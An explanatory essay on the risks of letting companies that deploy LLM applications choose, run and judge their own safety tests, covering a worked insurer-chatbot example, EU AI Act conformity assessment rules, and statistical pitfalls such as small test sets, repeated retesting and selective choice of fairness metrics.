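# Risks of Letting Deployers Define and Run Their Own AI Safety Tests

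## Who chooses the test, who runs it and who judges the result

Many companies now offer products that run on somebody else's large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text. For example, a bank may use one to run an assistant on its website, and a hospital may use one to summarise patient records. The provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own business. Before launch, somebody has to find out whether the product is safe and reliable enough. Often this is the deployer, which writes a test, runs it and decides whether the score is good enough.

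Product regulation has used a similar arrangement for decades. In the European Union, makers of machines, radios and toys can often declare on their own responsibility that their goods meet the rules. These declarations have a longer record than research on deployers' own AI tests, which goes back only a few years.

### Testing a model and testing an application

Providers test their models largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. But customers rarely use a model on its own. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual parts of the application around the model. An input filter screens the customer's message. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions about tone and forbidden topics. A search step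 may fetch passages from the deployer's documents for the model to use, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it.

Each of these parts can fail even when the underlying model does well on every benchmark. Dias argues in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that model-level tests overlook the risks introduced by prompts, filters, interfaces and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data). IMDA warns that fine-tuning can erode the safeguards a provider has built in. An application can also give the right answer even though its search step fetched irrelevant documents, so a good score on final answers may hide a fault that will show up later. IMDA therefore recommends testing the parts as well as the whole.

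### One test, taken apart

Suppose an insurer rents a model from a provider to run a chatbot that answers customers' questions about home and motor policies. The insurer's team writes 60 test cases, each a customer message with a note on what a good reply contains. A second LLM reads the chatbot's replies and marks each one pass or fail. If at least 57 of the 60 replies (95%) pass, the chatbot goes live.

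A custom eval tests an AI application for one particular use. It consists of test cases, a grader and a pass threshold. The grader determines whether an answer passes, and can be a fixed rule, a person or another model. A language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge.

The team must first decide what could go wrong. Most obviously, the chatbot could give wrong answers about cover. It might also reveal another customer's claim, give worse advice to people who write poor English, or obey a message telling it to ignore its instructions. IMDA names five common risks (inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to manipulative prompts) and leaves each organisation to choose the ones that matter to it.

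The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives some evidence of which risks deployers choose to test. The foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Deployers listed inaccuracy as a risk for 15 of the 17 applications, unfair bias for five and inappropriate data disclosure for three. The short timetable then cut the lists further, and some risks that deployers had ranked as high priority went untested. Leaving out a risk may be reasonable, since a tool that tidies up code for engineers may have no bias problem worth looking for. But a harm that the insurer leaves out of its tests cannot lower its score. A test suite's coverage is the share of important situations, components or harms that it exercises, and this can't be inferred from the 95%.

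Whoever writes the 60 messages also has to imagine the customers sending them. Staff who know insurance may well write in whole sentences and use the correct terms, whereas a real customer might type "pipe burst kitchen gone am i covered". IMDA advises deployers to include novices and experts, direct and roundabout questions, and people with bad intentions. It suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, so whether 60 is enough depends on whether home and motor insurance counts as one narrow topic, which the insurer also decides. Most of the testing firms in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases.

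Deciding what counts as a pass is harder than it seems. A common measure is "faithfulness", meaning how well a reply fits the source text. The AI Verify Foundation points out that this can mean either that the source supports the reply or only that the source doesn't contradict it. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that their garden shed is covered, but the policy document doesn't mention sheds. The reply fails under the first meaning and passes under the second. Whoever writes the instructions for the LLM judge chooses between the two, perhaps without noticing. LLM judges can also be inconsistent between runs and biased towards longer answers, according to IMDA. Human graders are prone to criteria drift, where their idea of a good answer changes as they grade more answers.

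The 95% pass mark is plausible. In a guest article in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI uses the same figure as an example. But IMDA holds that no universal baseline can exist and that each organisation must set its own threshold, preferably before testing, so that nobody changes it after seeing the score. To choose one, the insurer could check how often its call-centre staff, or the previous version of the chatbot, answered the same questions correctly. For the most serious harms, such as harmful replies to a customer who mentions suicide, IMDA wants a threshold of zero failures on the test set.

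An average also gives every failure the same weight. The three replies that can fail while the insurer's system still passes might be clumsy greetings, or they might tell three customers that they have flood cover when they don't. The second case is probably a false pass, where a test marks a system as acceptable when it is not. IMDA makes the same point about an application that is 99% accurate but fails dangerously in the other 1% of cases, and tells testers to read the failures before accepting the result.

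Suppose instead that only 55 replies pass. The insurer can rewrite the system prompt and rerun all 60 cases, which IMDA recommends because fixing one failure can cause another elsewhere. It can also decide that two of the cases were unfair, that the judge was too strict, or that 90% is a realistic threshold after all. Any of these decisions may be right. LLM judges make mistakes, and IMDA allows a lower threshold where other safeguards catch the errors, provided that the organisation documents its evidence. The insurer could also run the test again without changing the chatbot, and a near miss might become a pass because the same message can get a different reply the second time. The guidelines are voluntary, so the company decides whether to tell outsiders which of these it did.

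### Three decisions and three kinds of assessor

Each of these choices is part of choosing the test, running it, or judging or publishing the result. The insurer has most of its discretion when choosing the test, before the chatbot has answered any messages, because that is when it picks the harms, the imaginary users, the grader and the pass mark.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 19 people who build LLM products, similarly separates what to assess, how to measure it and what level counts as good, and stresses that setting the level is a value judgement. In product safety, the field that deals with such questions is conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. Slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarise it in four questions: how should the product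 perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, separates testing from attestation, the formal statement that a product meets its requirements, so a laboratory can report test results without anyone having declared the product acceptable.

Assessments are usually named for the assessor's relation to the product. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, an online guide to American practice, defines first-party assessment as done by the supplier, second-party assessment as done by a customer or user, and third-party assessment as done by someone independent of both. The insurer's custom eval is a first-party assessment of the chatbot, and the insurer chooses the test, runs it and judges the result. If the insurer tries out several providers' models before renting one, that is second-party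 assessment, because the insurer is a customer.

Outside testers vary in how independent they are. Dias distinguishes assurance firms under contract to a developer or deployer from organisations such as universities and civil society groups, and according to the NIST slides, a third party still has a financial interest in the assessment itself. An outside tester may also control only one of the three decisions. The Singapore pilot's rules required an external firm to do the testing, but the deployers defined the risks. The outside firms helped design the tests and ran them, but they had no mandate to report publicly how any application performed, and the organisers did not seek access to the results.

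### How product rules divide the work

Since 1985 the European Union has mostly kept its product laws short. The laws set "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's guidance document *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2016*, which the Commission has since updated.

Three recognised European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, develop these standards. A manufacturer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities start by assuming that the product meets the matching legal requirements. The European Union's *Conformity assessment*, a guidance page for businesses, states that using the standards is voluntary.

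In a self-declaration, also known as a supplier's declaration of conformity, a supplier states on its own responsibility that a product meets the rules. The supplier can rely on its own tests or on those of a laboratory it hires. Carnahan and Phelps say that self-declaration generally suits cases where a faulty product would do little damage, penalties are adequate, or somebody can remove bad products from the market. The EU has a procedure called internal control, in which the manufacturer or provider assesses conformity itself, with no outside body. The EU's AI Act also uses this procedure.

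When the law requires an outside check before a product is sold, the manufacturer goes to a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to do these checks. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Notification* explains that the state informs the Commission and the other member states of its choice. The body may certify only the kinds of product listed in its notification, so one notified only for machinery cannot certify protective clothing.

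An accreditation body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial enough for its particular tasks, but does not examine the products.

In market surveillance, public authorities check products already on the market and can act against those that break the rules. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a 2019 EU regulation. Self-declaration depends heavily on this surveillance, because it may be the first outside check a product receives.

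The three decisions end up in different hands under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's custom eval | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| A buyer's trial of a provider's model | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Self-declaration under a harmonised standard | Standards body | Manufacturer or a laboratory it hires | Manufacturer |
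| Outside assessment under a harmonised standard | Standards body | Notified body, manufacturer or both | Notified body |
| Market surveillance | Lawmakers and standards bodies | Public authority | Public authority |

### Where the comparison with products breaks down

A manufacturer that declares conformity usually measures its product against a standard that other people wrote, whereas the author of a custom eval also writes the standard. Standards written by others can still be bad. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the cord and leaves out the heating element, so it cannot show that the pot is electrically safe. But a rival, a regulator or a consumer group can read that standard and notice the omission, while the insurer need not show its 60 cases to anyone outside the company.

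EU manufacturers may also use their own technical specifications, which narrows the contrast, but they then have to explain in more detail how the product complies. The Commission's 2016 guide adds that the manufacturer carries the burden of showing that its specifications are adequate, more often than not through a process involving a third-party body. A custom eval carries no such extra burden of evidence unless another rule adds one.

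The other difference is that a deployer knows less about the design of its product. The maker of a kettle chose the heating element and can take the kettle apart. A deployer usually reaches its model through an API, a connection that sends text to the provider's computers and brings text back. The deployer cannot see what happens in between. The people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed mostly worked this way. Some had collected plenty of evaluation data but still could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search step or the model, so they were unsure what to fix.

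The provider can also change the model after the deployer has tested it. Providers update their models often, sometimes without explicit version numbers, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing LLM applications. The insurer's score of 57 out of 60 could then be out of date even though the insurer has changed nothing. A deployer can avoid surprise updates by downloading a model with open weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and running it on its own machines, but it still has no equivalent of a kettle's wiring diagram to show how the model works.

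### What the deployer knows

Deployer testing is still worthwhile despite these risks, and general benchmarks are a poor substitute for it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on profiling models for particular applications, tried the same configuration change in three deployments and measured how accurately the system recognised what users wanted. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points in the first, fell by 3.4 in the next and stayed the same in the last. If the same change can help one application and harm another, a score obtained elsewhere is weak evidence about the insurer's chatbot.

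The deployer also knows things an outsider would have to ask about. One company in the Singapore pilot ran a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public services and utilities, and was most concerned about content that might offend local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. Dias notes that a widely used benchmark for bias leaves out caste, so testers in India have had to adapt it or build their own. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of colonoscopy report summaries, where a wrong number of polyps might make an otherwise good summary unacceptable. The pilot's participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content.

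Cost and speed are also reasons to let deployers run their own tests. Many of the pilot's tests took the deployer and the testing firm 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and IMDA advises testing again after every significant change to the model or the prompt. An in-house team can retest without negotiating access for an outside firm each time.

These are good reasons for the deployer to help choose the cases and run them often, but weaker reasons for it alone to decide that 57 out of 60 is good enough. The usual argument for keeping the tests and results private is confidentiality, and it has some force. Privacy and security limits held up testing in five of the 17 pilot projects, and some testers did not want to reveal much about their methods or how the applications worked internally.

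## What current rules let companies assess for themselves

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, specifies which AI products need an outside check before anyone may use them and which ones the company may assess itself. The Act is therefore good evidence of how much discretion a company may have, but not of how companies use it, because the relevant duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

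### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The Act's strictest product requirements cover only "high-risk" systems, and the provider is the first to decide whether its system qualifies. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose that the provider specifies. However, the law firm Freshfields reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid that classification merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Its instructions, advertising and technical documents also count.

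The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two ways for a system to be high-risk. It may be a product covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a third-party assessment. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, recruitment, credit scoring or the administration of justice. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurer's chatbot from the earlier example only answers questions about home and motor cover, so it is probably not high-risk, in which case the Act's conformity assessment would not apply to its 60 test cases. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists transparency and data protection duties for customer-service systems like this, and adds the high-risk rules only if the system feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

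Even a use on the Annex III list can escape. Under Article 6(3) a provider may claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
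- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. For other systems, the wording is open to dispute. For example, a company selling software that summarises case files for judges could call this preparatory work, even though a summary that leaves out a fact might change the judgment.

The provider has to write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and hand over the reasoning if a national authority asks for it. No authority has to agree first. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration duty but deleted two points from the entry, including a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. Outsiders can therefore learn from the database that a provider has claimed the exemption, but not the provider's reasons.

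### Who can skip the outside check

Conformity assessment of a high-risk system falls on the provider. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, makes the provider responsible for getting the assessment done before sale or use, drawing up the declaration of conformity and affixing the CE marking. Whether the provider can do the assessment alone depends on the kind of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments set out:

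| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2–8 (for example recruitment, credit scoring, justice) | Provider | None |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, as the provider prefers | Harmonised standards or common specifications must exist, without restrictions |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body | None |
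| Products under Annex I, Section A | Depends on the law for that product | To avoid a notified body where that law allows it, the manufacturer must apply standards for the product and for the AI |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt as an alternative to harmonised standards. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

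Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider makes three checks. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation.

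Annex VI contains no test cases or pass mark. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale but lets them choose the metrics and thresholds, as long as these are set beforehand and suit the system's purpose. Singapore's IMDA gives deployers similar advice about setting the threshold early, but following it is voluntary.

This is looser than the usual arrangement for products such as kettles and toys, where someone other than the manufacturer writes the standard. Article 43 lets providers of biometric systems assess themselves only if they follow such a standard, and the rules for Annex I products are similar. The other seven of the eight areas in Annex III have no such condition. A provider of recruitment software, for example, may use internal control whether or not it follows a standard, although following one would give it a presumption of conformity.

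Assessment by a notified body is more demanding. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and keeps the quality system under surveillance. It can ask for further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. The outside assessor therefore still begins with tests that the provider designed, and the provider chooses which notified body to use.

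Some high-risk AI systems in products covered by Annex I do not have to go to a notified body, even though Article 6(1) classes them as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer keeps that option, and a high-risk AI component does not by itself require it to use a notified body. To use the option, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

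The European Parliament and Council also took machinery out of this scheme. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count. The boundary is still unclear, which matters a great deal for applications whose prompts and models change every few months. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think tank report from June 2026, the Commission's AI Office is still developing guidelines. In the meantime, the provider has to judge for itself whether a new model version is a substantial modification.

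### What deployers owe

An employer that buys finished recruitment software is a deployer and does not have to assess the software's conformity. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. The employer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and tell workers and applicants about the system. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

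Article 26 contains no general duty to test a system before use. The employer could read the instructions, train its staff and start using the software without testing it on any of its past applicants' CVs.

Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies providing public services must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use of AI for most Annex III uses. The requirement also covers any deployer using AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* explains. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives banks and insurers as examples.

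The deployer describes how it will use the system, including how often and for how long. It also describes who may be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. This may well make a company think about people its test cases would have missed. But every required item is a description or a plan, so a deployer could complete the assessment without ever running the system. In similar cases, it may also reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, and the Omnibus lets it include relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

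A company that builds its own application is in a different position. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act regulates a model separately from a system built on it, and that a system's provider can also be its deployer. Suppose the insurer builds a tool for pricing life policies on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name. It is then both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, and it assesses the tool under internal control. This assessment is the Act's closest equivalent to a custom eval, but it also requires a declaration of conformity.

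Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can also become the provider of a system it bought if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that buys a general writing assistant and uses it to rank job applicants would fall under the third case and take on the provider's duties, including conformity assessment.

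The original provider must then help. Since the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. That would partly help deployers who can otherwise see only a model's inputs and outputs. However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer who does so anyway has all the duties of a provider but less information for meeting them. Article 25 separately requires a provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including model suppliers, on the information and access it needs. A small firm may not be able to get generous terms from a large AI company.

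### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. The delay covers classification, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, so it also postpones Articles 26 and 27.

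The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the late creation of national authorities. According to CERRE, the Commission originally proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and guidance, but the legislators preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules may start before the standards are ready.

In early 2026, only the draft standard on quality management had been through public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Nannini and colleagues describe the others, on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality and bias, as working drafts still under confidentiality restrictions. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts straight after a positive enquiry vote. A finished standard gives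 a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The amended Act also lets a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could stay on the market for years with no conformity assessment. Frequent updates may end this exemption sooner for LLM applications, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

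### A self-certification in practice

Nobody has had to complete the Act's procedure yet, so the closest thing to a worked example comes from researchers. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assesses software that reads emotions from faces, used in an art installation where a film changes with the viewer's expression. The assessment uses a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which works like a long questionnaire and covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

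In tests, a rebuilt version of the original model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. The documentation had reported accuracy but not confidence, the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. Confidence averaged about 27%, when an even spread over the four emotions would give 25%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, was 1.38. The maximum for four options is about 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4), so the model was almost as uncertain as it could be. The data also lacked labels for race, age and gender, which made a fairness check impossible.

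Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, added images and used software to label the faces by demographic group. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above their minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 78.7%. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

The exercise improved the software and found faults that the paperwork had hidden, but it is much weaker as evidence that the final system deserved its pass. The team assessed only two of the six areas and, for lack of time, left out others it had also rated as medium risk. The old and new accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the 14-point gain is not a like-for-like comparison. Higher confidence is not necessarily better either. If the final confidence and accuracy figures describe the same images, the model's confidence was about ten points higher than its accuracy.

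The fairness result is the most troubling. Accuracy was above 68% for every age group under 70 but only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over. Autischer and colleagues reported this openly and wrote that other uses would need a fix before certification. They had found no more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. Accepting the gap may be reasonable for an art installation, but the same people built the system, judged which gaps were acceptable and awarded the pass despite a difference of more than 22 points.

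They acknowledge that the pass also does not amount to legal conformity. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the procedure, quality management system or declaration that the Act requires. Emotion recognition also counts as biometrics, so if the high-risk rules applied before the standards were available, Article 43 would require the provider to use a notified body instead of certifying itself.

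### Self-assessment in Britain and Colorado

The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in 2026, helps public-sector teams assess their own projects. Its suggested treatments for risk include logs that make a system auditable and testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, object that the toolkit does not explain how independent the testers must be. Its wording could allow testers from another team in the same organisation. Ghanem and Al-Bander's own scale of independence runs from self-review, through a second team under the same management and an outside firm paid by the organisation it audits, to an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays.

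Colorado's legislature put more of the burden on deployers. Its 2024 AI law, as passed, required many companies using AI for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or insurance to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year. The assessment had to include the metrics used to evaluate the system's performance, which goes further than the EU's Article 27. The deployer could do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and the state's attorney general could demand to see it. In 2025, before any of these duties applied, the legislature postponed their start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to write a deployer duty than as a guide to what Colorado companies must do today. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires an independent audit.

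### The case for internal control

Cost and speed are reasons to let providers assess themselves, just as they are reasons to let deployers run their own tests. Legislators passed the Omnibus with complaints about compliance costs in mind, and simplified the paperwork for small and medium-sized firms.

Assessors are also scarce, or at least the system for appointing them is late. The European Parliament and Council let notified bodies already approved under certain product laws assess high-risk AI in those products, provided they apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months. Requiring notified bodies to assess every recruitment tool and credit model as well would create a queue, and a hurried outside assessment might be of little use.

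However, nobody outside the company needs to see the test before the system is in use. Authorities can demand the documentation later, and can order a provider to fix or withdraw a system, but they first need a reason to look. With consumer goods, an injury often provides that reason, such as a burn from a faulty kettle. But a person wrongly rejected by recruitment software may never find out that the software was at fault, and the employer may not either.

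The NIST primer's conditions for self-declaration are only partly met here. Authorities can take software off the market more easily than a physical product sold in large numbers, which favours self-declaration. But another condition is that a product's failure would do little damage, and losing a job or a loan is more than a little damage. I find it hard to see why a lack of standards should mean that an emotion-reading art installation needs an outside assessor when a tool that scores loan applicants does not.

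The Act lets the Commission move the other Annex III uses to the notified-body procedure, in whole or in part, after considering how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Providers do not have to start using internal control for these systems until December 2027, so the evidence for that decision does not exist yet.

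## Why a test chosen by the tested party can mislead

A company that chooses its own metrics and pass marks can pass an unsafe system by honest mistake, such as running too few cases or overlooking important ones, or by making choices that favour a pass. Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, formal models and small demonstrations, which can establish that a test can mislead, and by how much, but not how often companies' tests actually mislead.

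### What 60 correct answers prove

Suppose the chatbot answers all 60 of the insurer's test messages correctly. If it fails in a share p of conversations, and the test cases are independent and representative of what customers send, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 60 cases the exact formula gives 4.9%, so a perfect score is compatible with up to about 4,900 failures in 100,000 conversations.

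The true rate may be much lower than that. But the insurer's rule also allows three failures. If exactly three of the 60 replies fail, the chatbot meets its 95% target, yet the same method gives an upper bound of about 12.4% on the failure rate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a harmful system would get a clean result. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would complete a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, compared with 299 for a model that fails once in 100. Kaur uses these figures partly to defend testing, since a modest test gives good evidence about common failures. It gives weaker evidence about rare ones. The insurer can use a small test to find out whether its chatbot often misreads policies, but even a few thousand clean cases would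 not show that it never mishandles a message from a suicidal customer.

A careful report would give an upper bound on the failure rate along with the score. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which describes software that turns plain English into engineering models, reports no failures in 604 cases. It also reports with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.5%, but only for inputs like those tested. The insurer could do the same at no cost, but saying that its failure rate is "probably below 5%" would be less appealing to customers than reporting a score of 60 out of 60.

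Independence between test cases is hard to achieve. If the team writes ten versions of each of six questions, a chatbot that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand others. Kaur's correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the 60 cases count as about 32 independent cases, and the upper bound rises to roughly 9%.

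Running each message only once can hide failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% under repeated sampling, even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Results also depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. Its estimates change depending on whether "failure" means only harmful replies or also includes missing refusals and gibberish.

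### Messages nobody thought to test

The 4.9% bound applies only to messages like those in the test. Suppose 20% of real customers mix English with another language, the chatbot gets all of their questions wrong, and no test case includes such messages. The chatbot could still score 60 out of 60. Running 6,000 cases of the same kind could lower the bound to 0.05% without detecting any of these failures.

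Kaur makes the general point that a system can show no failures in a test and still fail close to 100% of the time in use. This can happen if it fails only on inputs that the test almost never includes, and real users send almost nothing else. To put any limit on failures in use, the tester has to assume something about how the test cases relate to real messages.

More testing of familiar cases does not show how a system performs in untested ones. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) presents a formal model of companies that describe their own test conditions. It uses an earlier result about "regret", the extra loss from a decision compared with the best one available. If the tests miss a share ρ of real use, worst-case regret is at least ρ/2, however precise the tests are elsewhere. The company would see the same test results whether the untested part worked perfectly or failed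 completely.

A test can miss failures that affect a small group of customers even when it includes some of them. By deVadoss's formula, if other customers get wrong answers 2% of the time, a group making up 6% of customers could get them half the time while the overall rate stayed under 5%. A representative set of 60 messages would contain only three or four from that group. For a group making up 1% of customers, a representative test must be 100 times as large as a separate test of that group, so it is much more efficient to test the group separately.

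Dangerous failures may also cluster on a few questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found a small set of medical questions on which many models chose the same dangerous wrong answer. Several of these questions had dangerous-error rates above 60%, averaged over six ways of deploying the models. A hospital whose test happened to omit these questions would get a much better score. Asking a second model to check the first might not help, because relying on agreement among strong models also tended to fail on the questions that individual models got wrong.

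The insurer can reduce these blind spots by taking test messages from call-centre transcripts instead of inventing them. Access to those transcripts is one advantage a deployer has over an outside tester, but it only helps if the deployer is willing to use them.

### Changing the result without changing the chatbot

Now suppose that the chatbot gives a wrong answer in 10% of conversations: 4% of those about home insurance and 16% of those about motor insurance, which are equally common. The insurer can greatly improve its chance of a pass without fixing anything:

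| What the insurer does | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| Tests 60 representative cases once and requires 57 correct | 14% |
| Lowers the pass mark from 57 to 54 (90%) | 61% |
| Tests up to five times, with 60 fresh cases each time, and reports the first pass | 52% |
| Tests only questions about home insurance | 78% |

Any of these could be innocent. Criteria drift might explain a lower pass mark, and testing only home questions is right if the chatbot will answer only home questions. A reader who sees just the final score can't tell these cases from manipulation.

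deVadoss points out that if a company may retake a test as often as it likes under the same rule, the overall chance of a false pass approaches certainty. A known statistical remedy is for the regulator to halve the permitted chance of a false pass at each attempt, which keeps the total below a fixed limit. After several attempts, however, the test becomes so strict that even a good system will rarely pass. deVadoss also considers a scheme in which companies earn back some of that permitted chance by passing. This keeps good systems in use for longer, but it limits the proportion of passes that are false rather than the chance that any false pass occurs.

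### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

A company can also measure several things and report the one that looks best. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent metrics. It would fail all five about 33% of the time (0.8^5), so it would pass at least one about 67% of the time. Real metrics often overlap, which lowers that figure, and if all five always agreed it would be 20%. If the metrics are independent, requiring a pass on all five would cut the unsafe system's chance to about 0.03%, but a safe system with a 95% chance on each would pass only about 77% of the time.

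In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use the term to mean hiding an algorithm's unfairness by choosing what to measure or report. A company can keep one metric and add or remove the attributes it analyses, such as race, age or marital status. It can also keep the same attribute and try different metrics until one gives the result the company wants.

Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated both on a US survey of medical spending with 134 yes-or-no attributes, using a model that predicts how much health care people use. For race, the equal opportunity metric showed a gap of 12.1 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant because its 95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 23.8, excluded zero. After they applied a standard correction for making 134 comparisons, the interval widened to between −9.3 and 33.4. It now included zero, so the gap was no longer significant. The gap in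 error rates also lost significance, but the gap in how often the model gave each group a positive prediction remained significant.

Scientists use such corrections to avoid reporting effects that are due only to chance. But a company that wants to report no discrimination can exploit them by adding irrelevant attributes to the test until the interval is wide enough to include zero. The corrected interval is still consistent with a gap of 33 points, so it is very poor evidence of fairness. A company claiming its system is fair should show that the data rule out gaps large enough to matter, for the same reason that it should put an upper bound on failures.

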